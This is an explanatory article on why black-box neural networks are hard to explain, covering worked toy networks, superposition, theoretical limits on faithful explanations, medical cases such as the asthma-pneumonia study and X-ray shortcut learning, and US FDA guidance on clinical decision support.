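# Explaining black-box models in medicine, self-driving cars and military systems: why it is hard and how it is attempted

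## What a black-box model is

A black-box model is a computer model whose outputs people can observe but cannot explain, even when they can see every number inside it. Most such models today are neural networks, programs that turn an input, such as a chest X-ray, into an output, such as "pneumonia", through a long series of multiplications and additions using numbers that no person chose. They help doctors diagnose patients, steer cars and pick out military targets. The field that tries to explain their outputs is called explainable AI or interpretability.

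People expected reasons for decisions before black-box models existed. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, observe that laws and institutions depend on someone being able to reconstruct how a decision was made. A bank customer may ask why their credit limit is low, for example, or a court-martial may ask a soldier to explain his actions. Engineers can reconstruct the decisions of hand-written software. In Rudner and Toner's simplified example, an aircraft autopilot follows if-then rules, such as lifting the nose if it drops, and an engineer can later look up which condition triggered which response. An engineer can't do this with a neural network because it contains no such rules.

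### One input through a small network

Suppose a car has a camera and a radar. Each sends a 1 when it detects an obstacle and a 0 when it doesn't. The engineers want the system to output a 1 as a warning when exactly one sensor detects an obstacle, because one of the two is then probably wrong. The car is invented, but the numbers that follow come from *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, which uses them for an abstract version of the same task.

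The network has two inputs, a middle layer of two units (A and B) and one output unit. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant called the bias. A and B then replace any negative total with zero. A unit's final result is its activation, which varies with the network's input. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, which stay fixed after training.

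A and B each multiply the camera's signal and the radar's signal by 1. A has a bias of 0, and B has a bias of −1. The output unit multiplies A's activation by 1 and B's by −2, and has a bias of 0. The network therefore has nine parameters.

If the radar detects something but the camera doesn't, A computes 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 and B computes 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. The output is 1 × 1 − 2 × 0 = 1, so the flag goes up. If both detect something, A computes 2 and B computes 1, so the output is 2 − 2 = 0 and the flag stays down.

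| Camera | Radar | Activation of A | Activation of B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network relies on replacing negative totals with zero. Without that step, its layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum of camera and radar, and the best weighted sum for this task outputs 0.5 every time. This is because a radar detection has to raise the output when the camera detects nothing and lower it when the camera also detects something, and one fixed multiplier for the radar can't do both.

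Training finds the nine numbers automatically. It starts from small random values, runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose the parameter that should be −2 is still −1.5 and the other eight are already right. With both sensors at 1, the output is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, but it should be 0. The squared error is 0.25, and calculus gives its slope with respect to the parameter as 1. With a step size of 0.1, the parameter moves to −1.6 and the output drops to 0.4. Real training, called gradient descent, corrects all the parameters at once and repeats this over many examples.

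The examples specify what the output should be but not what A or B should do, which is why the textbook calls such layers *hidden*. It also notes that gradient descent would usually not find whole numbers like these, and that its result depends on the random starting values. Other settings work equally well. Doubling B's incoming weights and bias (to 2, 2 and −2) and halving its outgoing weight (from −2 to −1) leaves the network's output the same for every input. The original outgoing weight of −2 therefore has meaning only in combination with the numbers around it.

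### The same thing with 307 million parameters

Alan Turing remarked in 1948 that machines of this sort can behave in very complicated ways once they have many units. Jurafsky and Martin (2024) quote the remark at the head of the neural networks chapter in *Speech and Language Processing*. As an example of a network's size, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes ViT-Large, a vision transformer with 24 layers and 307 million parameters. Vision transformers are a common type of network for images.

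The model first cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so an image 224 pixels square becomes 196 patches. It turns each patch into a list of 1,024 numbers, adds numbers that encode the patch's position, and puts one extra list in front to collect the result. In each of the 24 layers, an operation called attention mixes information between the lists, and then a small network with 4,096 hidden units, laid out much like the one in the car, processes each list separately. After the last layer, a final step computes the answer from the extra list. The 24 small networks hold about 200 million of the model's 307 million parameters.

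Someone reading the parameters at one per second, without sleeping, would finish in about 9.7 years. A language model with 70 billion parameters would take about 2,200 years. The reader would then have seen the complete model but still couldn't explain a single output. Each image also produces its own activations, with more than 19 million in the hidden units alone, which would take another seven months to read. A single activation rarely represents one nameable thing, because networks tend to mix several properties in the same unit.

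Rudner and Toner's example of a readable model predicts a salary from age and years of schooling by multiplying each by one number and adding the results. Each parameter applies to one input, so a person can see directly how the prediction depends on age, whereas no parameter in ViT-Large corresponds to "tumour" or "pedestrian".

### Unreadable and secret are different problems

"Black box" is therefore a loose name, since a network's developer can open the file and look at any number in it. Rudner and Toner call the term "not quite right" for this reason. Researchers understand the mathematical operations, but they don't know how the millions of numbers relate to the things people care about, such as why a network mistook a cat for a dog.

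A model can also be called a black box because its owner refuses to show it to outsiders. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes functions too complicated for any human to comprehend from proprietary functions, and notes that some models are both. Her main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin cites evidence that the formula is not complicated, and she reports that three short rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest just as accurately. If the formula is that simple, publishing it would explain most of how COMPAS reaches its predictions. By contrast, Dosovitskiy and colleagues released trained ViT models for anyone to download, but access to them doesn't explain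 why ViT produces a given output.

Outsiders who study commercial language models face both secrecy and unreadability. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) point out in *Surrogate Fidelity* that most users get only the text and, at best, the probabilities of a few likely next words. The team had to leave the Claude and GPT-5 families out of its comparison because they expose no probabilities. The distinction between the two problems matters to rule-makers because a duty to disclose the parameters would remove the secrecy without making the models easier to understand.

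### What the basic terms mean

The car's network has only nine parameters, so it isn't really a black box. That makes it a good example for defining the terms, because anyone can check a proposed explanation against what the network computes.

An *explanation* is an account of why a model gave its output, in terms that the person asking understands. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, add that these terms should come from knowledge of the task's domain, and that explanations should ideally be if-then rules. For example, "The flag went up because A was 1 and B was 0" may be true, but it is useless to a driver, who needs to be told that the radar detected something and the camera didn't.

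An *interpretable model* is one simple enough for a person to follow directly. The engineers could have programmed the rule "flag if exactly one sensor detects something" instead of using a network, and the rule would have needed no separate explanation. Researchers disagree about how simple a model must be. Zhang and colleagues would count even the source code of the Linux operating system as interpretable, although it is overwhelming. Rudin thinks no all-purpose definition is possible and asks that the model's form be useful to people in the relevant field, which often means using few variables.

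A *post-hoc explanation* is an explanation of a model that has already been trained. One way to produce one is to build a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates the original's outputs. *Fidelity* is the share of inputs on which the two models give the same output. For example, the surrogate "flag if either sensor detects something" matches the network on three of the four possible inputs but not when both sensors are at 1, so its fidelity is 75%. Rudin argues that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell which cases those are. She doesn't see perfect fidelity as a solution either, because a simple model that always matched the network could replace it.

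The figure also depends on which inputs one counts. Suppose that the engineers log 100 moments on the road, ten of them in fog. The network raises the flag in nine of the foggy moments, when the camera misses an obstacle that the radar picks up, and once in clear weather. The surrogate "flag if there is fog" agrees with the network in 98 of the 100 moments, but a surrogate that never flags anything agrees in 90, because flags are rare. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a remedy for such lopsided data: computing fidelity separately for each kind of output. On the ten flagged moments, the fog rule then scores nine out of ten and the rule that never flags scores zero.

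So the fog rule does well even on the stricter count, but it is false as an account of the network, which receives no information about fog. An explanation is *faithful* if it names what actually produced the output, and the fog rule does not. Rudin argues that a mistake of this kind happened with COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the tool's scores, found that race mattered in the simple model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a simple model that uses race can match a model that doesn't. Rudin's point is that this evidence leaves open whether COMPAS itself uses race.

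Chlenski and colleagues measured something similar in eleven language models. They gave the models yes-or-no questions about a passage, deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time, and recorded how far each deletion moved a model's confidence towards yes or no. They then measured how well one model's numbers predicted another's, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the median pair, agreement was 0.72 on the confidence itself but 0.45 on the effects of the deletions, and every pair agreed less on the deletions. These were independent models, not surrogates trained to imitate each other. Part of the gap also arose because the models agreed on the right answers, and the gap reversed among questions that both models answered correctly. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that models with similar outputs reached them for similar reasons.

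In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation sounds to people. The fog rule is highly plausible because people know that cameras struggle in fog. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who relies on a model's stated reasons. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and so loses something. Even "the sensors disagree", which has perfect fidelity, is a slightly loose description of the car's network, because no unit in it compares the sensors. Unit A counts detections, and unit B responds only when there are two.

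Authors use these terms differently. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanation tools, uses "fidelity" to mean how well an explanation reflects the factors behind a model's decision, which is called faithfulness above. Neither property guarantees anything about the world outside the model. If the radar mistakes a drain cover for an obstacle, "only the radar detected something" is still a faithful explanation of a false alarm. Similarly, *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found that some surrogates imitated a network closely but predicted the real data worse than a plain linear model fitted directly to that data.

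An explanation can be *local*, accounting for a single decision, or *global*, accounting for the whole model, or it can cover a group of similar inputs. In the earlier case where only the radar detected something, "the flag went up because of the radar" is correct as a local explanation, because without that detection the output falls to 0. It is wrong as a global explanation, because once the camera has detected something, a radar detection takes the flag down. The surrogate "copy the radar" therefore has a fidelity of 100% on the two inputs where the camera detects nothing and 50% over all four.

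Local explanation methods have this limit by design. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review of medical AI, gives a standard method, which is to choose, from the simple models *g* that might stand in for the network *f*, the one with the smallest value of L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*). L measures how badly *g* mismatches *f* in the neighbourhood π of the case being explained, and Ω measures how complicated *g* is. A wider neighbourhood usually means either a worse match or a longer explanation. For the car, one short sentence covers all four inputs without any mismatch, but a global explanation of ViT-Large would have to hold for every image it might be given.

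## Why a large network has no short and complete explanation

A global explanation of a model like ViT-Large is difficult for two separate reasons. Networks mix many properties of the input in the same units, so nobody can explain a network one unit at a time. Even if researchers separated the properties in every unit, a complete description of complicated behaviour might still be too long for anyone to read.

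### Several properties in the same units

In an ideal image classifier, one unit would respond only to dog snouts and another only to the colour red. Researchers have found some units like this, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that they seem rare in large language models, where most units are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to a mixture of unrelated things. The paper examines one possible cause, *superposition*, in which a network represents more properties than it has units. It can do this by giving each property a direction, which is a fixed pattern of activations across several units.

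Suppose two units in a driving network have to record three properties of a scene: a cyclist, a puddle and a road sign. These units can take negative values, unlike A and B in the car's network but like the numbers that a vision transformer passes between its layers. On a graph with unit 1 as the horizontal axis and unit 2 as the vertical axis, each property is an arrow of length 1, and the three arrows point 120 degrees apart. The cyclist's arrow is (1, 0), the puddle's is (−0.5, 0.87) and the sign's is (−0.5, −0.87). When several properties are present, the network adds their arrows.

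A later layer reads a property back by multiplying each activation by the matching number in that property's arrow and adding the results. The sum is 1 when the activations match that arrow and −0.5 when they match either of the other two.

| In the scene | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cyclist reading | Puddle reading | Sign reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyclist | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
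| Puddle | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Sign | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Cyclist and puddle | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the later layer then replaces negative readings with zero, a lone cyclist gives readings of exactly 1, 0 and 0. Two units can therefore store three properties without error, provided only one property appears at a time. When a cyclist and a puddle appear together, each gets a reading of 0.5, so the layer picks out the right two properties but at half their true strength. A more elaborate calculation could restore the full strength by assuming that at most two properties are present. But when all three are present, the arrows cancel and the activations are the same as for an empty road. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, points out that no readout could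 tell those two scenes apart.

An engineer who looks at unit 1 alone might label it "cyclist detector", because it reaches 1 for a cyclist. But it falls to 0.5 when there is also a puddle, and to 0 when there is a sign as well, even though the cyclist is still there. It also gives −0.5 for either a puddle or a sign alone, so it can't distinguish them. Unit 2 is no easier to label, because it reaches 0.87 for a lone puddle but drops to 0 when there is also a sign. If she switches unit 2 off to see what it does, the network's reading for a lone puddle is 0.25 for puddle and 0.25 for sign.

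Researchers often label a unit by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for a theme. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), cited by Shi and colleagues, found coherent themes for randomly chosen directions about as often as for trained units, so a convincing theme is weak evidence about what a unit does.

Storing properties this way makes sense if they are rare. Suppose a network has only one unit for two properties, each present in 1% of images independently of the other. If the unit records only one property, the network misses the other in 1% of images, and the average squared error is 0.01. If the unit goes to +1 for one property and −1 for the other, the network fails only when both are present. That happens in 0.01% of images and produces two errors each time, so the average is 0.0002. Shi and colleagues calculate that sharing the unit gives the lower error whenever each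 property is present in less than half of images.

Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learned such arrangements in training. The networks had to compress five artificial properties of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the properties were nearly always present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80% of the time, they stored four properties as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90% they stored all five in a pentagon. Larger networks have far more room, because the number of nearly separate directions grows exponentially with the length of the list of numbers. In a list of 1,024 numbers, like those in ViT-Large, two randomly chosen directions typically overlap by about 0.03, compared with 0.5 in the driving example.

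How much of this happens in real networks is less certain. Elhage and colleagues studied toy models and wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They published their paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an interpretability research website, and not in a peer-reviewed journal. Shi and colleagues, whose survey is a preprint, add that polysemantic units can arise without superposition. For example, a network with two units and two properties might store each property along a diagonal, so that both units respond to both properties even though there are enough units for each property to have its own. Nobody has measured how much of the mixing in trained networks comes from each cause. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) also questions the assumption that a property corresponds to a single direction. These doubts don't make single units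 a safer guide, because the diagonal arrangement would mislead the engineer too.

If superposition is the main cause, Elhage and colleagues suggest that the network behaves like a noisy version of a much larger one with a separate unit for each property. Researchers who untangle it, for instance with sparse autoencoders (covered in "Finding features and circuits inside the network"), would get parts that are easier to name, but more of them than the original had units, which would make it hard to keep the explanation short.

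### More possible models than short explanations

How long a complete explanation must be depends on the behaviour it describes, however neatly the network stores its properties. For example, a model might answer yes or no based on ten yes/no inputs, such as symptoms. The inputs can combine in 2^10 = 1,024 ways, and a model can answer yes or no to each, so there are 2^1024 possible models.

There are fewer than 2^101 possible explanations of up to 100 bits, which is about 14 characters of plain text. Each can completely describe at most one of the models, so explanations of this length cover fewer than one model in 2^923. Covering all the models would take explanations of about 1,024 bits, which is long enough to list a model's answer to every combination.

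Allowing an explanation some mistakes doesn't help much. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) applies a standard bound from probability theory. For a possible model picked at random, the chance that a given explanation matches it on at least three quarters of the 1,024 combinations is at most e^−128. With 2^101 explanations available, the chance that any of them matches that well is still below 2^−83. Nearly every possible model therefore differs from every 100-bit explanation on more than a quarter of its inputs.

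Rao states this result for explanations almost as long as the full list of answers, which can't be right. An explanation could list 768 of the 1,024 answers and use one more bit to give the more common answer among the other 256. It would then get at most 128 answers wrong, or one in eight. The argument still works for explanations of 100 bits.

Rao compares an explanation with a particular model by their *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that gives the right output for every input. Changing the programming language changes this length by no more than a fixed number of bits. In the *complexity gap theorem*, Rao proves that if an explanation's complexity is lower than the model's by more than a certain constant, the two disagree on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the program for the explanation would also be a program for the model,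 so the model couldn't be more complex than the explanation.

The theorem is almost true by definition, and it guarantees only that a simple explanation will disagree with the network on at least one input. ViT-Large accepts any grid of pixels of the right size, including random static that no camera would ever produce. The theorem holds whether the explanation fails only on static or on every pedestrian in a wheelchair, so it doesn't show how common or dangerous the disagreements are. Rao also concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can follow and negligible error. The gap theorem alone can't support that conclusion, because one disagreement on an input that never occurs is compatible with a negligible average error.

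It is also hard to know which models the theorem affects, because a network with many parameters may have low complexity. "Answer yes if an odd number of the inputs are yes" perfectly describes one of the 2^1024 models. With two inputs instead of ten, it is the car's rule for raising the flag. A network with 307 million parameters that had learned this rule exactly would still have a one-sentence explanation. At 32 bits each, ViT-Large's parameters take up about 9.8 billion bits, but this is only an upper limit on its complexity (leaving aside the short program needed to run them). No general procedure can compute the true figure. Trained networks also learn from data with regularities, so they are not random picks from all possible models. A few sentences probably couldn't reproduce everything ViT-Large does, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

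Short programs can be hard to understand, too. An encryption routine may fit on a page, yet nobody can look at a message and predict the encrypted result. Rao treats complexity as a stand-in for the mental effort of understanding a model, but low complexity means only that a short description exists, and a person may still be unable to use it.

### Difficult tasks, good performance and long explanations

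Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that when a task is complex and the model performs it well, an explanation can't be both short enough to interpret and completely faithful. Their paper and Rao's are preprints without confirmed peer review.

By "completely faithful" they mean that a fixed program can use the explanation to compute the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. This is closer to perfect fidelity than to faithfulness as defined earlier, because it concerns what the model does rather than what made it do so. They note that the result extends to the network's internal workings if one counts its internal numbers as part of the output.

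With lengths measured in bits, their inequality is:

E[−log₂ Q(Y|X)] + E[ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c

E is the average over the inputs X and correct outputs Y that occur in the task. Q(Y|X) is the probability the model gives to the correct output, so −log₂ Q(Y|X) is a penalty for poor performance, equal to 0 when that probability is 1 and 3 when it is 1/8. ℓ is the length of the explanation. C(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output from the input, and measures the task's complexity. The constant c depends on neither the model nor the task.

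This follows from data compression. Anyone with a completely faithful explanation can compute the model's probabilities and then specify the correct output in about −log₂ Q(Y|X) further bits, because likely outputs can have short codes. The explanation and the code together form a program that produces the correct output, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program. The extra logarithm accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

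Suppose a model writes radiology reports, and the shortest program that produces the correct report from a scan averages 10,000 bits. If the model's penalty averages 2,000 bits, a completely faithful explanation of each report must average about 7,970 bits (roughly 1,140 characters of plain text), ignoring the constant. A better model would have a smaller penalty and so need a longer explanation. Each explanation covers only one scan. A single explanation for all scans would have to be at least as long as the longest of them, give or take a constant.

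But 1,140 characters is less than a page. The minimum is so low because a program can always just print the output, so the bound can't exceed the output's length by more than a constant. For a model that answers only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", the bound is therefore never more than a constant and rules out nothing of interest. "93% pneumonia, 7% no pneumonia" would count as a completely faithful explanation for one scan, although it gives the doctor no reason for the prediction. The result matters more for models that generate long texts or images.

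The argument also depends on the task being complex. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that there is little hope of computing C in practice. They call it a hypothesis that no short program can write good text, and base it on the fact that text generation did not work well before large language models. They leave explanations that are only partly faithful to future work. They recommend keeping the performance and the short explanations, giving up complete faithfulness, and explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application. They want AI governance to assume that explanations will always be incomplete.

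### Shorter explanations for one region or one question

An explanation can be much shorter if it doesn't have to cover every possible input. If the answers of the earlier model with ten yes/no inputs follow no pattern, a full description takes about 1,024 bits. But if a doctor already knows seven of the inputs for a patient, the other three can combine in only eight ways, so eight bits are enough to list every answer the model could give about that patient.

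There are 128 ways to fill in the seven known inputs, and 128 lists of eight bits add up to 1,024 bits again, so dividing the model into regions hasn't compressed it. The division helps because the doctor needs only one of the lists, but she can't use that list for the next patient if any of the seven inputs is different.

Rao proves in general that, for a given length, the best local explanations are on average at least as accurate as the best global one, when accuracy is measured by the worst error in the area an explanation covers. This is because any explanation that works everywhere also works in each neighbourhood.

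For a model whose output changes gradually, a complete explanation can be far longer than an explanation of a single case. Suppose that each input runs from 0 to 1, that the outputs for any two cases differ by no more than the distance between their inputs, and that an error of 0.1 is acceptable. One way to describe the whole model is to divide the input space into equal boxes and record one output for each. Rao's construction needs 64 boxes for two inputs and about 1.1 trillion for ten, although some models will have a much simpler description. One number is enough to describe the model within a distance of 0.1 from a single case. Rao claims that local explanations also stay short in larger neighbourhoods, but the proof leaves out the bits needed to store a separate number for each box.

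That single number also shows that a short local explanation may convey little. "The risk is about 0.8 for anyone very similar to this patient" may be accurate, but it doesn't identify which of the patient's symptoms matter. The doctor may learn more by asking a specific question, such as whether the answer would change if the patient had no fever. Someone with access to the model can find out by running it twice, and the result takes one bit to report, however complicated the model is elsewhere. How much each input contributed is harder to determine, and impossibility results also limit some methods of scoring inputs (see "Scoring the inputs behind one decision").

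## What medical decision support must explain

Doctors, hospitals, patients and regulators have different questions about a medical model. The doctor who asks about her patient's fever has to accept or reject a single recommendation, so she needs to know what it is based on and whether the model lacks something she can see. A hospital wants to know if the model will work on its own patients, who may be older or sicker than those in the training data. A patient who contests a decision wants to know what part the model played and which facts about him influenced it, because some of them may be wrong. A regulator has to decide whether the product can go on sale and what its maker must tell users.

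None of them needs to read the model's parameters, but they can't rely on accuracy figures alone, as a study of pneumonia patients showed in the 1990s.

### Why asthma looked protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a study that compared ways of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The paper reports that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical model that adds up weighted inputs. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

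The researchers also tried a method that learns if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read the result, and one rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Doctors knew of the danger and usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds, in slides about the project, that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. Caruana and colleagues list 46 inputs, which cover history, examination, laboratory tests and X-ray findings, but not the intensive care that followed.

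Suppose that the death rate for all patients is 11 in 100. Among asthmatic patients, 20 in 100 would die if doctors sent them home, but 5 in 100 die after intensive care. If every asthmatic patient in the records received intensive care, a model trained on those records would predict a death rate of 5 in 100 for asthmatic patients and rank them among the safest. That prediction is accurate only if they continue to receive intensive care, so if a hospital relied on the ranking and sent them home, 20 in 100 would die instead of 5.

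The researchers inferred from the rules that the networks must have learned the same pattern, but they did not observe it in the networks directly. They knew of ways to repair this error, such as retraining without the asthma input, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. Pregnant women, for example, might also get prompt treatment, which would make pregnancy look protective. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

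Later work suggests they were right to worry. Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 patients from the project, of whom 10.9% died. The model uses a separate curve to convert each input to a score, then adds up these scores and the scores for ten pairs of inputs. The scores are in log odds, where a 10% risk is about −2.2. An age of 86 adds 0.35, which on its own raises a 10% risk to about 14%. The model's AUC was 0.858, slightly better than the 0.843 of logistic regression on the same data.

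The asthma curve again showed a lower risk, and so did the curves for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract about this work, adds that the 1990s network probably learned the chest pain pattern as well. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule learner had produced no rule about chest pain. The heart rate curve revealed that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had recorded every normal rate as 0.

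A readable model shows a pattern but not its cause. The curve for chest pain shows only that patients with that history died less often. A doctor still has to work out why and decide whether to delete the curve, and she can do neither unless she knows the pattern is there.

The test results could not have warned her, because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so a model scored better if it treated asthma as protective. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, argues that whether a model is correct depends on its use. He considers the unrepaired model good for health insurers, presumably because they want to predict deaths under usual care, but he would repair it before a doctor used it to choose a treatment.

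### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

The misleading input in the pneumonia study was a named variable, whereas an X-ray network receives only pixels. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found that the pixels can reveal where an image was taken. They trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested them on new images from the same places and on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

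| Training images | AUC on new images from the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH only | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both, in their original proportions | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| Both, with pneumonia equally common | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Both, with nearly all pneumonia at Mount Sinai | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network scores 0.931 on the two hospitals' images combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's. The combined score is higher because it includes comparisons between a pneumonia image from one hospital and a clear image from the other, and the hospital an image came from is a strong predictor of its label. At Mount Sinai 34% of the images had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH, so Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia images and NIH supplied 80% of the clear ones. Zech and colleagues found that ranking images by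 hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

They then trained another network to name the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. One strong cue was the metal token that technicians place on patients to mark left or right. Covering the tokens would not have hidden the hospital, because when the researchers divided each image into 49 regions, on average 36 of them were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

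Training at a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem either. A network identified without error whether a portable X-ray came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's system stored images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

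The last two rows of the table come from an experiment that tested whether networks exploit such differences. The researchers drew groups of 20,000 patients, 5% of whom had pneumonia, and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. When 9.9% of patients at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH had pneumonia, its score rose at the training hospitals and fell in Indiana.

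The network trained on both hospitals did better in Indiana than either network trained on one, so the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 mainly shows that 0.931 was too high an estimate of how well it would work elsewhere. Indiana also had only 39 pneumonia images, so the 95% confidence interval there is wide, from 0.745 to 0.885. The difference would still matter to a hospital that bought the network. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the network wrongly flagged 29% of the clear images from the training hospitals and 77% of those from Indiana.

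*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) describes a similar fault in COVID-19 detection networks that seemed accurate but failed at new hospitals. Explanation methods indicated that the networks relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. A 2025 paper, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, cites such shortcuts as a major reason researchers had produced so few clinically usable models a year into the pandemic, and warns that adding more data doesn't necessarily help.

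The source of the data seems to matter. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each detect one particular shortcut. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. The networks found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open dataset from computer scientists, but none in three datasets that medical professionals curated.

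A hospital can test a model on its own patients, and the Indiana result shows why it should. But DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing on outside data can't establish that a network relies on medically relevant signs. Zech and colleagues give an example that shows why. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. Hospitals everywhere use these tubes, and the network could pass a test at any of them. In an emergency department it would then miss the patients who have no tube yet, who are the ones still waiting for a diagnosis. A hospital therefore also needs to know what the network responds to, or at least to test it separately on untreated patients. (Whether thorough testing can replace explanations altogether is a question for "Deciding whether an opaque model is needed".)

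### When US law asks for the basis of a recommendation

Under a 2016 US law, the 21st Century Cures Act, some software that advises health professionals does not count as a medical device, which spares its maker the requirements for devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out how it reads the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document of 29 January that replaced a version from earlier that month. The software has to meet four conditions:

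- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
- It works from medical information, such as symptoms and test results.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The independent-review condition comes close to a duty to explain, but it is only a condition for an exemption. Software that fails it can still reach the market as a device under FDA oversight. An X-ray network can't qualify for the exemption, however good its explanations, because it analyses an image. So the condition doesn't decide whether hospitals may use the kind of network that Zech and colleagues studied.

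To satisfy the condition, FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the inputs it needs. They should also describe in plain language the general method, the data it relies on and the results of clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and flag problems such as missing values. These recommendations apply even if the software is complex or proprietary, but FDA also advises developers to avoid information overload. The guidance is not binding, and developers may enable the review in some other way.

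*2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, reproduces FDA's examples of how much a tool must explain. In one, a hypothetical tool reads a patient's record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and names the intended users and patients. The tool still doesn't meet FDA's standard, because the doctor can't tell which items in the record it considers or which key variables influenced the recommendation, and lacks the details needed to judge whether the results apply to the doctor's own patients.

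A different hypothetical tool, which suggests follow-up options for a patient with chronic lung disease based on age and daily step count, passes. It gives the doctor a plain summary of how the algorithm uses the two inputs, a comparison with similar patients, and a warning if days of step data are missing. This explains the specific recommendation, and no one has to give her a complete description of the model.

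In the asthma case, a doctor would have needed to see the key variables. If the 1990s network had gone into use with a screen that listed only its inputs and test results, she would have seen asthma among the inputs next to a high AUC, and nothing would have looked wrong. She could have caught the error only if the screen had shown that asthma *lowered* her patient's predicted risk. The display would also have to be faithful, but FDA's recommendations for this condition include no test of whether the variables shown actually produced the output, so a plausible but false list might pass.

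Software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, fails the condition because a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review anything. It is therefore a device. FDA adds that time pressure worsens automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. Whether doctors who do have time catch more errors has to be tested (see "Testing whether explanations help people catch errors").

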